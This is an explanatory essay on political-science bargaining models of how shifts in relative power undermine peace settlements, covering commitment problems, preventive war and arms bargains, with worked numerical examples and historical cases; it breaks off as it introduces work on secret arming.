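# Shifting Relative Power and the Breakdown of Peace Settlements

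## What does a peace settlement have to do with relative power?

A peace settlement is the set of terms on which former or potential enemies agree to live without fighting. It may be a treaty, such as the Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648, or the Vienna settlement of 1815, in which the powers that had beaten Napoleon redrew the map of Europe. It may also be tacit, as when two states leave a border where it is without signing anything about it. Some settlements last for generations and others collapse within twenty years. One long-standing explanation for this difference is how the parties' relative strength changes after they agree.

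The terms of a peace settlement tend to reflect how strong each side is when they sign it. In *War and Change in World Politics*, the political scientist Robert Gilpin (1981) argued that the great wars of history ended in new borders and rules that matched the new distribution of power. But relative power keeps changing after the signing, as economies grow at different rates and armies adopt new weapons, while the terms stay the same.

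Researchers usually define relative power as each side's chance of winning if the parties fought now. That chance depends on factors such as the size and quality of the forces, the economies behind them and the skill of the commanders. If state A has a 0.6 chance of beating state B, then B's chance is 0.4. A power shift is a change in these chances over time. The party whose chance increases is the rising state and the other is the declining state, even if the declining state is getting stronger in absolute terms. As Levy (1987) points out in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, a state whose forces are growing still has reason to worry if its rival's are growing faster.

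### The range of terms that both sides prefer to war

In the model from *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006), states A and B dispute something worth 1 in total, such as the land between their capitals. A has a share x and B has the rest, 1 − x. Either state can go to war instead. A then wins everything with probability p, and B wins everything with probability 1 − p. Fighting destroys a share d of the prize whoever wins, so war is worth p(1 − d) to A on average and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B.

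If p = 0.6 and d = 0.2, A expects 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 from war and B expects 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. A therefore prefers any share above 0.48 to fighting, and B prefers any share above 0.32, which leaves A less than 0.68. Both prefer a settlement to war if A's share is between 0.48 and 0.68, and this is the bargaining range.

The range is 0.2 wide because its width always equals d. Its lower end is p(1 − d), and its upper end is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d), which simplifies to p(1 − d) + d. The two states' expectations from war add up to only 1 − d because fighting destroys the rest. If they do not fight, they can share that d. The width does not depend on p, so a range exists whenever war destroys something, however unevenly matched the states are.

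Powell shows that if B gives A exactly what A expects from war, A has no reason to fight, and B keeps everything the fighting would have destroyed. B is therefore better off conceding than fighting, no matter how large the concession is. Even a very weak state has something to bargain with. If A were certain to win (p = 1), it would still expect only 0.8 from war, so B might keep as much as 0.2. Slantchev (2014) explains in *National Security Strategy* that a doomed opponent can still impose the costs of fighting, and the stronger side will concede something to avoid them.

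*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives the best-known version of the argument, using a pot of $100. Two players can agree on how to split the pot, or each can pay $20 for an even chance of winning all of it. The gamble is worth $30 to each player, so any split that gives each of them more than $30 leaves both better off than gambling.

Fearon makes three assumptions, none of which he thinks strong, to show that there is a range of settlements both sides prefer to war. The parties must recognise that there is some true chance of victory, even if their estimates of it differ. They must not like gambling for its own sake. And the prize must be divisible, which looks doubtful when the quarrel is over, say, which prince will take a throne. But states can add money or other concessions to a deal, and they can in principle draw lots. A draw that gave A a 0.6 chance of the whole prize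 would be worth 0.60 to A and 0.40 to B, against the 0.48 and 0.32 that they expect from war. Powell goes further and holds that the losses from fighting guarantee such a range even when the prize is indivisible or the parties like to gamble.

Differing estimates of the odds are the more serious problem in practice. If each of Fearon's players felt sure of winning, each would value the gamble at $80, and no split of $100 could satisfy both. Such disagreement is a leading explanation of war, separate from the explanation by power shifts, in which the two sides may agree exactly on how strong each is today and will be in ten years.

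### When relative power moves

If p, A's chance of winning, rises by Δ, both ends of the range rise by Δ(1 − d). Suppose A and B settled on a share of 0.60 for A when A's relative power was 0.6, and A then grows stronger while d stays at 0.2.

| A's relative power | A expects from war | B expects from war | Bargaining range (A's share) | Does 0.60 still suit both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.48 to 0.68 | yes |
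| 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.56 to 0.76 | yes |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.64 to 0.84 | no, A would rather fight |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.72 to 0.92 | no, A would rather fight |

The old terms can survive a fair amount of change in relative power. A's share of 0.60 stays inside the range as long as A's relative power is between 0.5 and 0.75. Within that band, A may want more but will not fight for it, so B has no reason to concede more and the terms stay the same. The less of the prize a war would destroy, the narrower the band and the more fragile the settlement. If fighting destroyed only 0.05 of the prize, the same terms would survive only while A's relative power stayed between about 0.58 and 0.63.

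Past 0.75, A does better by fighting than by keeping the terms. B is happier with the terms than ever, since they give it 0.40 and war would give it 0.16. As Slantchev shows, the two sides can never both gain by fighting, because their shares under any settlement add up to 1 and their expected payoffs from war add up to less.

A settlement can now fail in two ways. The rising state, A, may wait until it is strong, demand a larger share, and go to war if B refuses. Or B, the declining state, may see the shift coming and attack before it happens. In every row of the table B prefers the existing terms to war, so its reason to attack appears only when it compares rows. War today, when A's relative power is 0.6, is worth 0.32 to B. If B waits until A's relative power is 0.8, it may have to accept terms worth as little as 0.16. Whether B does better by attacking now depends on how fast the shift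 comes and how much B values the future.

### Preventive war and preemptive attack

A war that a declining state starts for this reason is a preventive war. Levy's *Preventive War* defines it as a strategy of using force to forestall an adverse shift in the distribution of power, and sums up its logic as "better now than later". The declining state fears that its bargaining leverage will shrink, that its rival's demands will probably grow, and that any later war will be fought on worse terms. The immediate dispute, such as one over a province or a tariff, is secondary to these fears.

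Preemptive and preventive attacks are different, though people often use the words interchangeably. A state attacks preemptively when it thinks the enemy is about to strike and wants the advantage of moving first. Levy classifies Israel's 1967 strike on Egypt's airfields as preemptive and its 1981 strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as preventive. The reactor posed no immediate threat, but Israel's leaders feared the power Iraq might have later. A state acting preemptively would rather avoid war but believes it is imminent, whereas a state acting preventively wants war soon to avoid a worse one later. A state with a preventive motive need not fire the first shot. According to Levy, German leaders in 1914 wanted to check the growth of Russian power, yet they insisted on letting Russia mobilise first so that it would be blamed.

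The bargaining model separates the two, because preemption requires only an advantage to whoever attacks first, not a change in relative power over time. Suppose, with d still at 0.2, that A wins with probability 0.7 if it strikes first and 0.5 if B does. A will now refrain from attacking only if its share is at least 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and B will refrain only if A's share is at most 0.60. The range of divisions that keep both from attacking, which ran from 0.48 to 0.68, now runs from 0.56 to 0.60. If A's two chances of winning differed by more than 0.25, no division would keep both from attacking. Fearon, who first worked this out in a similar form, doubts that real first-strike advantages are often that large. He did not find leaders reasoning that way even in July 1914, when they put an extreme value on striking first. He thinks it more plausible that such advantages narrow the range and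 so aggravate other causes of war.

Preventive motives seem to Levy the more common and more important of the two, but he knows of no war that they were sufficient to cause on their own. He prefers to speak of a preventive motivation, one cause among several, rather than of preventive wars as a type.

### The idea before 1995

The idea that a shift in relative power can end a peace settlement goes back at least to Thucydides. In the fifth century BC, Athens and Sparta made a truce that was to last thirty years. In its fourteenth year, the Spartans voted that Athens had broken it and that they must go to war. In *History of the Peloponnesian War* (Crawley's translation, 1914), Thucydides sets out the complaints on both sides but says the real cause was the growth of Athenian power and the alarm it inspired in Sparta, which "made war inevitable". He says this fear influenced the vote more than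 the arguments of Sparta's allies did.

Modern writers turned the remark into theories. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski argued in the 1950s that the danger is greatest when a dissatisfied challenger becomes as powerful as the leading state. Gilpin (1988), in *The Theory of Hegemonic War*, credited Thucydides with founding a general theory in which the division of territory, the ranking of states by prestige and the rules of trade become increasingly incompatible with the distribution of power, until a great war brings them back into line. Gilpin acknowledged that the theory cannot predict when such a war will come and does not settle whether the rising or the declining state will start it. He also conceded that Athens may already have passed its peak when the war broke out. This hardly mattered for his argument, since the Spartans believed that Athens was still growing and asked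 only whether to fight now or later. But the theory is harder to test if believing that a rival is growing can lead to war even when the rival is not.

Levy tried to explain how a power shift leads to war. He proposed that the preventive motivation varies in strength, depending on how fast leaders expect their state to decline, how far behind they expect it to fall, how likely they think a later war is, and how good their chances are of winning now with bearable losses. This at least allowed for the many shifts that ended peacefully, such as the one at the end of the nineteenth century, when the United States overtook Britain and Britain did not attack. Schweller observed in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* that power shifts have only sometimes led to war, although under a strict reading of power politics, a declining leading state should strike.

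Fearon's 1995 objection was more basic than the missing cases. He wrote that accounts of preventive war typically do not ask whether the rising and declining states could strike a bargain, perhaps one that extends over time, that would leave both better off than fighting. They assume that an expected shift in power can by itself make war rational, which he denied. The rising state wants to avoid being attacked while it is still weak, so it could make concessions now and promise restraint later. The declining state need not assume that a stronger rival will attack it, because war will still be wasteful then and there will still be a range of terms both sides could accept.

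The figures in the table support his claim. When A's relative power reaches 0.8, the share of 0.60 no longer satisfies it, but a share of 0.70 would, and B would still have 0.30 where war would give it 0.16. B loses something in a revision, meaning a change of terms by agreement without war, but much less than it would in defeat. If B fears the terms of a later revision, A can offer it more than 0.40 today to make up for the loss. War at either date destroys a fifth of what they are fighting over. Both sides know this and can see the shift coming. Why, then, would they ever fight instead of revising the terms?

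## Why would the parties fight instead of rewriting the terms?

The parties may fight because the new terms might not last either. In Fearon's explanation, a rising state can promise to make no further demands, but once it is stronger it will have reason to make them, and no authority above states can enforce the promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides know there is a deal they would both prefer to war, but the declining state cannot count on getting what the deal promises.

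### What the rising state can credibly promise

Commitment matters only if the parties bargain more than once, so suppose that A and B divide something worth 1 every year, such as the revenue from the land between them. Each values next year's revenue at δ times this year's, where the discount factor δ is below 1 and is close to 1 for patient parties. If δ = 0.99, the revenue of all the years together is worth 1/(1 − δ) = 100 today. A war settles the dispute for good, and the winner takes all revenue from then on, less the share d that fighting destroys.

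In Powell's version of Fearon's model, A wins with probability p if war starts in the first year and p + Δ if it starts later. Each year, B proposes a division, and A accepts it, rejects it or goes to war.

Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.3 now and 0.6 from next year on, with d = 0.2 and δ = 0.99. War this year is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 100 = 56 to B and 0.3 × 0.8 × 100 = 24 to A. In peace they have 100 to share, so many divisions would leave both better off than war. For example, if A took 0.40 of the revenue every year and B took 0.60, A would get 40 in total and B would get 60.

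But that deal would last only one year. In the second year A can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 a year from war, so it has no reason to keep accepting 0.40. B could refuse to concede more and fight, but war would now bring B only 0.32 a year, while giving A its 0.48 would leave B with 0.52. B will therefore give way, and both sides know this in the first year. Fearon notes that B has a commitment problem too. If B could bind itself to fight rather than accept larger demands, it would lose no bargaining power as A grew and would not need to attack early.

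In the first year, A can credibly offer B everything, because A is still weak and wants to avoid an attack. For later years, B can rely on A to give up only what A would not fight to take back, which is 0.52 a year. Together these offers are worth 1 + 0.99 × 0.52 × 100 = 52.48 to B. War now is worth 56 to B, so B attacks, even though the two sides can expect a total of only 80 from war and could have shared 100 without it.

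In symbols, B attacks if

(1 − p)(1 − d)/(1 − δ) > 1 + δ[1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d)]/(1 − δ)

The left side is B's payoff from fighting now, and the right side is B's payoff from the best peace that A can credibly promise.

B attacks to escape the peace it would otherwise have to accept, not because it fears a later attack by A. A will have no need to attack, because B will make concessions. In Fearon's example, the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq would not have invaded the United States even if it had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia. But Fearon argues that the United States fought to prevent Iraq from gaining great leverage over it through its reliance on oil. Saddam Hussein's character hardly mattered to the argument, since less competition among sellers of oil would have raised prices whatever he intended.

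Fearon also applies the argument to 1914, when German and Austrian leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russian leaders might have liked to promise not to push so hard in the Balkans that they endangered Austria-Hungary. He thinks nobody could have enforced such a promise, so it was not worth proposing. A stronger Russia could have pushed harder, and Austria would have had to give way.

### How large a shift it takes

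Multiplying both sides of the inequality by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives [δ(p + Δ) − p](1 − d) > d. As the parties become more patient and δ approaches 1, this becomes

Δ(1 − d) > d

B gains Δ(1 − d) by fighting now instead of next year, where Δ is the shift in the odds of winning and d is the share of the stakes that fighting destroys. B attacks if this gain exceeds d. If d = 0.2, the shift must exceed 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. When the parties are very patient, A's starting chance of winning does not affect the decision, and only the size of the shift matters.

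The table shows the outcome for several shifts when A starts at 0.3 and d = 0.2.

| δ | Δ | War now, worth to B | Best credible peace, worth to B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 56 | 60.40 | peace |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 56 | 52.48 | war |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 5.6 | 5.68 | peace |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 5.6 | 4.96 | war |

A jump of 0.3 leads to war when δ is 0.99 but not when it is 0.9. The first year's revenue is the only thing A can hand over before it becomes strong. That year is a tenth of the total value of all the years when δ is 0.9, but only a hundredth when δ is 0.99, which does little to compensate B for the bad years that follow. If δ were below 0.55, B would not attack even if A were certain to win next year.

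Patience can make conflict more likely when power is shifting, even though it usually helps people cooperate. In a repeated game, where the same players face the same situation again and again, patient players can keep a bargain going by threatening to stop cooperating if anyone breaks it. Powell (2004) shows in *The Inefficient Use of Power* that his condition for conflict never holds in such a game, because the players' power never changes. When power is shifting, the declining state stands to lose ground later, so the more it cares about the future, the more reason it has to act now.

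This motive cannot lead to war if fighting would be destructive enough. If fighting destroys at least half of the prize, Δ would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. If A's chance starts at 0.3, it can rise by at most 0.7, so even a war that destroyed 0.42 of the prize would destroy too much to be worth starting for this reason.

But d measures a lasting loss, a share of the revenue of every later year. A war that destroyed two years' revenue and had no later effect would destroy only about 0.02 of the total at δ = 0.99, and a shift of less than 0.03 would make it worth starting. The same devastation may therefore deter impatient leaders but barely deter patient ones, if they expect to recover from it. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell says a disadvantage of models with one-off costs is that the cost of war goes to zero as the players grow more patient.

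In principle, A could also prevent war by giving B more in the first year, for example by borrowing against its later revenue. In the case that ends in war at δ = 0.99, the best credible peace is worth 3.52 less to B than what it expects from fighting. If A could hand over that much more in the first year, B would have no reason to attack, and A would keep 44 instead of the 24 it would get from war. Powell compares A's difficulty to a lack of ready cash and suggests that access to capital markets or foreign aid might ease it.

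These calculations all assume that B keeps everything A would not fight for, which favors B. In Fearon's original model, A makes the demands and takes as much as B will accept without fighting, so from the second year on B gets only what it could expect from war. B attacks if δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning before and after the shift and c is a one-off cost of war to B. Suppose again that δ = 0.99, and that c = 14, so that war in the first year is still worth 56 to B. A rise in A's chance of winning from 0.30 to 0.31 is then enough to cause war. Past Powell's threshold of 0.25, war is therefore certain in the model whoever sets the terms. Below it, peace depends on how much the declining state can expect to keep of what the two sides save by not fighting.

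### First strikes and strategic ground

Powell's general condition covers any dispute in which each side can use some form of power to secure a share at a cost. Let V be the value of everything there is to divide from now on, and let W be what a side can secure by force. Conflict is certain if

δW_A(next year) − W_A(now) > V − [W_A(now) + W_B(now)]

The left side is the growth in what A can secure. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the total after each side gets what it could by fighting. In the example with δ = 0.99, the surplus is 100 − (24 + 56) = 20. If A's chance rises by 0.3, what A can secure grows by 23.52, which is more than the surplus, so there is war. If it rises by 0.2, the growth is only 15.6 and there is peace. With the 0.3 rise, B can secure 56 now and A can secure 47.52 starting next year, which add up to more than the total of 100.

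Powell found the same structure in models of coups, civil wars and even legislation. In a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, a rich elite that has lost power has little to lose from a coup only when the economy is bad. The poor majority would like to buy it off with years of low taxes. But good times will probably return next year, and once the threat of a coup is gone, the majority will raise taxes again. The elite knows this, so it stages the coup while the economy is still bad.

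Powell argues that a preemptive attack involves a shift in power even if neither army is growing. When B talks instead of attacking, it gives A the chance to strike first, which immediately raises A's chance of winning. This is why the first-strike advantage that leaves no division safe from attack is the same as the threshold for preventive war between patient parties. Both equal d/(1 − d), or 0.25 when d = 0.2.

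The concession itself can also shift power. Land such as the Golan Heights, which Israel captured from Syria in 1967, helps whoever holds it win the next war. A state might give up some of it if it could be sure that the other side would not use its new advantage to demand more. Fearon found that strategic ground leads to war only in restricted conditions. If the parties can transfer the land in small pieces that each change the odds of winning a little, the weaker side makes a series of small concessions and nobody fights. War becomes possible when the smallest feasible transfer changes the odds sharply, as handing over a mountain pass might.

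The size of the jump needed to cause war again depends on who sets the terms. In Powell's analysis, any jump can lead patient parties to war if the state that wants the ground sets the terms. If the state that holds the ground sets them, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d), which he considers less plausible for a piece of land.

Finland's war with the Soviet Union in 1939 may be a case of this kind. Stalin wanted tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. According to Fearon, the Finns refused largely because they feared that Stalin would use the islands to press them for more. Both sides clearly wanted to avoid the destructive war that followed. Fearon says only that Stalin's inability to commit to making no further demands may have contributed to the war, and he thinks that private information also caused problems.

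Some commitment problems involve no shift in power. Even a stable settlement may need both sides to keep arming to deter each other, and a state might prefer one war to paying for arms forever. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his Secretary of State that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. In Powell's model, at least one of two very patient states prefers war if fighting would destroy a smaller share of their joint resources than they spend on arms. For example, if they spend a quarter of those resources on arms each year and war would destroy a fifth, the settlement fails even though the balance of power is not shifting.

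### Terms that lag behind power

Many writers on rising powers give a simpler account, in which the terms of a settlement fall behind the distribution of power until one side is dissatisfied enough to fight. Gilpin's theory of great wars is one example. It is easy to read the commitment problem as a version of this account, in which war results from revising the terms too slowly.

In Fearon's and Powell's models, the parties can rewrite the terms in every period, so slow revision does not cause the wars. War can occur even when the terms match the distribution of power. Suppose A holds 0.30 of the revenue when its chance of winning is 0.3. A gets 0.30 a year in peace and would get 0.24 from war, while B gets 0.70 in peace and would get 0.56 from war, so neither is dissatisfied. B will still attack if it expects A's chance to double next year. Revising the terms more often would not help,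 because B attacks knowing that they will soon change against it.

If the terms lag behind the balance of power but no further shift is coming, B concedes in the model. B would rather give A what A expects to get from war than fight, no matter how far the terms have fallen behind.

Powell's *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (1996) gives probably the best formal case for the lag account. He modelled two states that exchange offers until one accepts or attacks. If the existing division is close to what they would expect from war, neither gains enough by force to cover the costs of fighting, and the probability of war is zero. As the gap between the division and the expected outcome of war grows, war generally becomes more likely. Powell noted that this result echoes Gilpin. It contradicts both the view that peace is safest when power is evenly balanced and the view that it is safest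 when one state is far stronger, because the probability of war in the model depends on whether power matches the existing terms.

In Powell's model, a gap between the distribution of power and the distribution of benefits leads to war only when each state is unsure how willing the other is to fight. Powell says that if the two states knew each other's payoffs, bargaining would never break down. He also keeps the distribution of power fixed, so fear of a future shift plays no part.

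Uncertainty about A's strength can lead B to risk war. Suppose A holds half of the prize, d = 0.2, and B knows that A's chance of winning is either 0.7 or 0.9, but not which. An offer of 0.72 will satisfy A in either case and leave B with 0.28. An offer of 0.56 will satisfy A only if its chance is 0.7. B keeps 0.44 if the smaller offer succeeds and expects 0.08 from the war that follows if it fails. If B thinks there is a 70% chance that A is the weaker type, the smaller offer is worth 0.7 × 0.44 + 0.3 × 0.08 = 0.33 to B on average, which is more than 0.28. B therefore makes the smaller offer and accepts a 30% risk of war. A cannot convince B that it is strong by saying so, because it would say the same if it were weak. The lag matters here because it forces B to guess how much to offer. Had the terms already given A 0.75, A would not have wanted to fight in either case, and B would not have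 needed to make an offer.

*A Theory of Power Wars* (Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari, 2020) offers a modern form of the lag account. In it, military power determines what a party can seize, and political power determines what it can get without fighting. A mismatch between the two is a key cause of war. The distinction explains why terms might not follow military strength. If the terms could adjust freely, and both sides knew the facts, the threatened party would concede.

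The two accounts therefore differ on who starts the war and when. If war happens because the terms lag behind the shift in power, the danger comes from the rising state after it has grown strong, and revising the terms in time would remove it. If war happens because promises cannot bind, the declining state attacks before the shift to avoid such a revision.

### Did the parties simply misjudge each other?

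Many scholars would look for the cause of war in what the parties did not know. Lake and Wan (2025) write in *Paradigm Shift* that the prevailing view in widely used textbooks is now that war is a failure of bargaining. They list private information, commitment problems and indivisible issues as the causes. Private information is what a state knows about its own forces or its willingness to fight that its opponent does not.

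Fearon argues that ignorance alone explains little, because states could tell each other what they know. But they have reasons to bluff or keep secrets. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side even odds if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its own strength, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have ruined the plan.

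Leaders also discount true warnings. In July 1914 the German foreign secretary wrote that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg", and when the Russians did warn Germany, their warnings had little effect. A state can make its warnings more believable by mobilising troops, which a less determined state would be afraid to do, but mobilising can itself lead to war.

Powell thinks private information is a poor explanation of long wars. Of the 123 civil wars that started between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. After a few years of fighting, each side usually has a good idea of what the other can do, so it is hard to see how private information could keep the war going. If ignorance were the whole problem, learning more about an opponent should also make a settlement easier. But sometimes a state fights because it has learned enough to conclude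 that it would rather fight its opponent than satisfy it. Powell interprets Britain's decision to fight in 1939 this way.

These points are stronger objections to private information as an explanation of why wars continue than of why they begin. Powell accepts that uncertainty may matter a great deal at the start. He suspects that opponents who can be satisfied settle early, and that the long wars are the ones that remain. He calls the emphasis on commitment a research "bet" based on limited evidence. He also admits that when bargainers have private information, almost any behaviour is consistent with some equilibrium of the game (a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone). Theory therefore cannot rule out private information as an explanation, and the choice between it and commitment has to depend on which fits the cases better.

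If private information about military strength were often a decisive cause of war, leaders should sometimes conclude during a crisis that an opponent who refuses to back down must be stronger than they had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of this, although leaders often revise their view of how determined an opponent is. He suggested that leaders' limited ability to reason might be a more important source of disagreement about relative power than secrets about weapons and plans.

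The two causes should also differ in how easy they are to see in advance. Lake and Wan repeat the political scientist Erik Gartzke's point that private information makes war unpredictable, because outsiders cannot know what even the parties do not know about each other. A commitment problem can arise without private information. If both sides agree on the odds of winning, the likely losses from war and the coming shift in power, an observer with the same facts could in principle tell that the settlement was in danger.

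In practice the two may work together. German leaders in July 1914 seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia, so Fearon doubts that fear of Russian growth caused the war by itself. He thinks this fear made Berlin much more willing to risk war, and that similar fears probably had the same effect on leaders in other wars.

Some scholars who accept the commitment problem doubt that it fully explains war. In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev object that the mechanism does not specify how fighting resolves the problem that caused it. Powell's model assumes the answer by having one side eliminate the other in a single war. Leventoğlu and Slantchev instead treat war as a series of battles, with chances to settle throughout. They find that the wish for peace can undermine peace, because when both sides want to settle as soon as possible, neither can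 credibly threaten a long war in response to a surprise attack, and deterrence fails.

For war to be certain in the example, A's chance of winning must rise by at least 0.25 between one round of bargaining and the next. Powell himself suggests that the shifts in military power caused by different rates of economic growth are too small to cause war in this way, although he finds it extremely hard to say what values would be realistic in such simple models.

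## Does it matter how fast power shifts, and who controls the shift?

Powell's doubt about economic growth rests on comparing one round of bargaining with the next. But growth might move the odds by 0.25 over ten or twenty years, and a declining state that looks ahead will count the whole decline. Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, let the shift play out over any number of periods. He found that a slow but persistent shift can also lead to war, and that the war may come only after a delay.

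### Small steps that add up

Suppose again that A's chance of winning rises from 0.3 to 0.6, that war would destroy 0.2 of the revenue for good, and that δ = 0.99. This time the rise takes six years, at 0.05 a year, so no single step comes near 0.25. While A is growing, it will give up all the revenue to avoid an attack, because it expects to be much stronger soon. The most B can count on from peace is therefore all the revenue for six years and 0.52 a year after that. This is worth 54.81, and war now is worth 56, so B attacks.

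The table shows what happens if the same rise takes a different number of years.

| Years the rise takes | Rise per year | Best credible peace, worth to B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 52.48 | war |
| 3 | 0.10 | 53.43 | war |
| 6 | 0.05 | 54.81 | war |
| 8 | 0.0375 | 55.71 | war |
| 10 | 0.03 | 56.59 | peace |

If the rise Δ takes n years at a steady rate, nothing A can credibly offer will prevent war when

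[δⁿ(p + Δ) − p](1 − d) > d

With n = 1, this is the condition for a single jump. As δ approaches 1, n drops out and the condition again becomes Δ(1 − d) > d, but Δ is now the whole rise. Very patient parties would therefore fight over a large shift however long it took. At δ = 0.999, the rise in the table could take more than eighty years and still cause war, while at δ = 0.95, spreading it over two years would be enough to keep the peace.

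A slower shift helps because A has more years to compensate B. But the table assumes that A hands over all its revenue while it grows, which no real state would do. If B instead kept its 0.70 share of the revenue until the rise was complete, a rise spread over twenty years would still lead to war.

The delay is easiest to see when growth starts late. Suppose A's chance of winning stays at 0.3 through the fifth year and then climbs by 0.05 a year. Both sides know this from the start, but B has no reason to attack in the first year. If A receives 0.24 a year, which is what it would get from war, B gets 0.76 a year in peace, compared with 0.56 from war. B therefore keeps the peace for four years and attacks in the fifth, just before A's chance begins to rise.

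Krainin presents these results as linking the commitment problem to older theories of power transition, which concern changes that take generations. The weak point is his assumption of complete information, which means B knows the whole path of A's growth in advance. A real government that tries to forecast relative power thirty years ahead is mostly guessing, and its rival's growth may falter. B gains more from waiting when its forecast is less certain.

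### When a concession is itself a source of power

In Krainin's model, power shifts on its own, but it can also shift when strategic territory changes hands. Ordinary land can have the same effect, since a state that gains a province also gains taxes and recruits, which it can use to demand the next province. The usual case against appeasement is that if one concession leads to another until nothing is left, the weaker side might as well fight at the start. Fearon (1996) tested that reasoning in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*.

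In his model, A chooses a division of the territory each year, and B either accepts it or goes to war. A's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held the year before, so a seizure strengthens A only from the next year on. The game has a single equilibrium, in which there is no war if three assumptions hold: the states do not like gambling, they can divide the territory as finely as they want, and a small change in territory changes the odds only a little. A takes just little enough territory that B would rather give it up than fight, and takes more the next year.

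In the simplest case, A's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, and each slice is c(1 − δ)², where c is B's one-off cost of war. If δ = 0.9, the discounted value of all years together is 10, counting one year as 1. If c = 1, each slice is then 0.01 of the territory, so starting from an equal division, B would lose everything in fifty years without a battle. Opponents of appeasement are right that concessions lead to more demands, but in this model B never does better by fighting than by conceding.

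How far the slicing goes depends on how much a state's chance of winning rises with its territory. With the same δ and c, suppose that an extra 0.1 of the territory adds only 0.05 to that chance. A's share then settles at about 0.7, so if A starts with 0.9, it gives land back. Fearon calls this defence dominance. Under offence dominance, suppose that an extra 0.1 adds 0.2. If A starts with more than 0.4, it gradually absorbs B. If it starts with less, it has to make B one concession after another until it has almost nothing left. Fearon finds much the same pattern under other bargaining procedures, provided that each side can always choose to fight and that the division keeps moving in one direction.

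A settlement can therefore fail without a war. B loses its half of the territory while the peace holds, and anyone who judged the settlement by the absence of fighting would call it a success.

War becomes possible again when the next piece of territory conceded would take A across a river or mountain range and abruptly raise its chance of winning a war. In Fearon's model, a jump of any size is enough to cause war if the parties are patient, but Powell traced that result to the assumption that war has a one-time cost, which matters little to patient parties. If war instead permanently destroys 20 percent of the revenue, only a jump of at least 25 percentage points is sure to cause it.

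Few mountain passes would change the odds by 0.25. A state's first nuclear weapon might.

### Trading away the shift itself

Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asked why a rising state would not give up some of its future strength. If it scraps ships or abandons a weapons programme, it reduces what it will be able to do later, so the other state no longer has to rely on its word.

His model has two rounds. The states divide a territory, as before, but they also divide military resources that determine each side's odds of winning in the next round. War never occurs in equilibrium, no matter how large the shift in power would otherwise have been.

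The example with a single jump shows why. If A's chance of winning rises from 0.3 to 0.6 in a year, B attacks and A can expect 24 from the war. If A gives up enough arms that its chance rises only to 0.55, the best credible peace is worth 56.44 to B, slightly more than war. A then gets 43.56, almost 20 more than it could expect if it kept those arms.

States do make bargains like this. Choiseul, the French foreign minister in the eighteenth century, chose to keep his navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers limited their fleets when the United States was building a navy "second to none" and Britain could not expect to keep up. The treaty involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 uncompleted ones. The European Coal and Steel Community of 1951 went further by putting French and German coal and steel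 under a common authority, which could give early warning if either side turned them to war. It did not hold back German growth.

Chadefaux suspects that such bargains are even more common than they look, because states that expect a hostile reaction often never start to arm. That may be true, but it makes his claim hard to test, since both a treaty and the absence of any need for one would support it.

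The bargain can break down when a state's power is hard to transfer or divide. A state cannot hand over its knowledge, training or morale, but Chadefaux does not think this matters much, because these mostly multiply the value of tanks and ships, which a state can give up. Indivisible weapons are a more serious obstacle. A state cannot give up a third of its first nuclear weapon, so it may have to choose between conceding too little to prevent an attack and conceding so much that it becomes the threatened party.

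Money and land cause a different problem, because they are useful in themselves and also make a state stronger. To slow its rise, a state might have to give up prosperity that it wants for its own sake. Chadefaux's example is China, which might not be willing to reduce its economic growth just to reassure its neighbors. Fearon's peaceful result assumed that both states value the future equally. Chadefaux shows that war can occur if the rising state is less patient than the declining one, because it will not make large concessions now in return for strength later. He speculates that a rising democracy and a declining autocracy would be the most dangerous pair, since elected leaders may be less patient. But nobody can observe patience directly, and he does not test the idea.

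Other states can also make it harder for a rising state to reassure a neighbor by disarming. Disarming weakens it against all its other neighbors, and if there are enough of them, this may harm it more than a war would. Chadefaux's model of this case leaves out alliances, which might reduce the harm.

Finally, leaders may be unable to win support for the bargain at home. When the government of Japanese prime minister Hamaguchi signed another naval agreement in London in 1930, many right-wing politicians and much of the army saw it as treason, and an assassin tried to kill him the same year. Even leaders who survive such opposition cannot guarantee that their successors will keep the agreement.

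A concession must also address what the other side fears. On 30 July 1914 the French prime minister, Viviani, ordered French troops to withdraw ten kilometres from the German border. This made a surprise attack less likely, but it did nothing about the growth of Russian power, which Germany feared, and the war began within days.

### Arming in secret

In Chadefaux's model, states have complete information, so the declining state can see exactly what the rising one has given up. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2014) drop that assumption in *Known Unknowns*. They observe that most large, rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investment, not economic growth. A state chooses whether to arm, and its rival's likely reaction can affect that choice.

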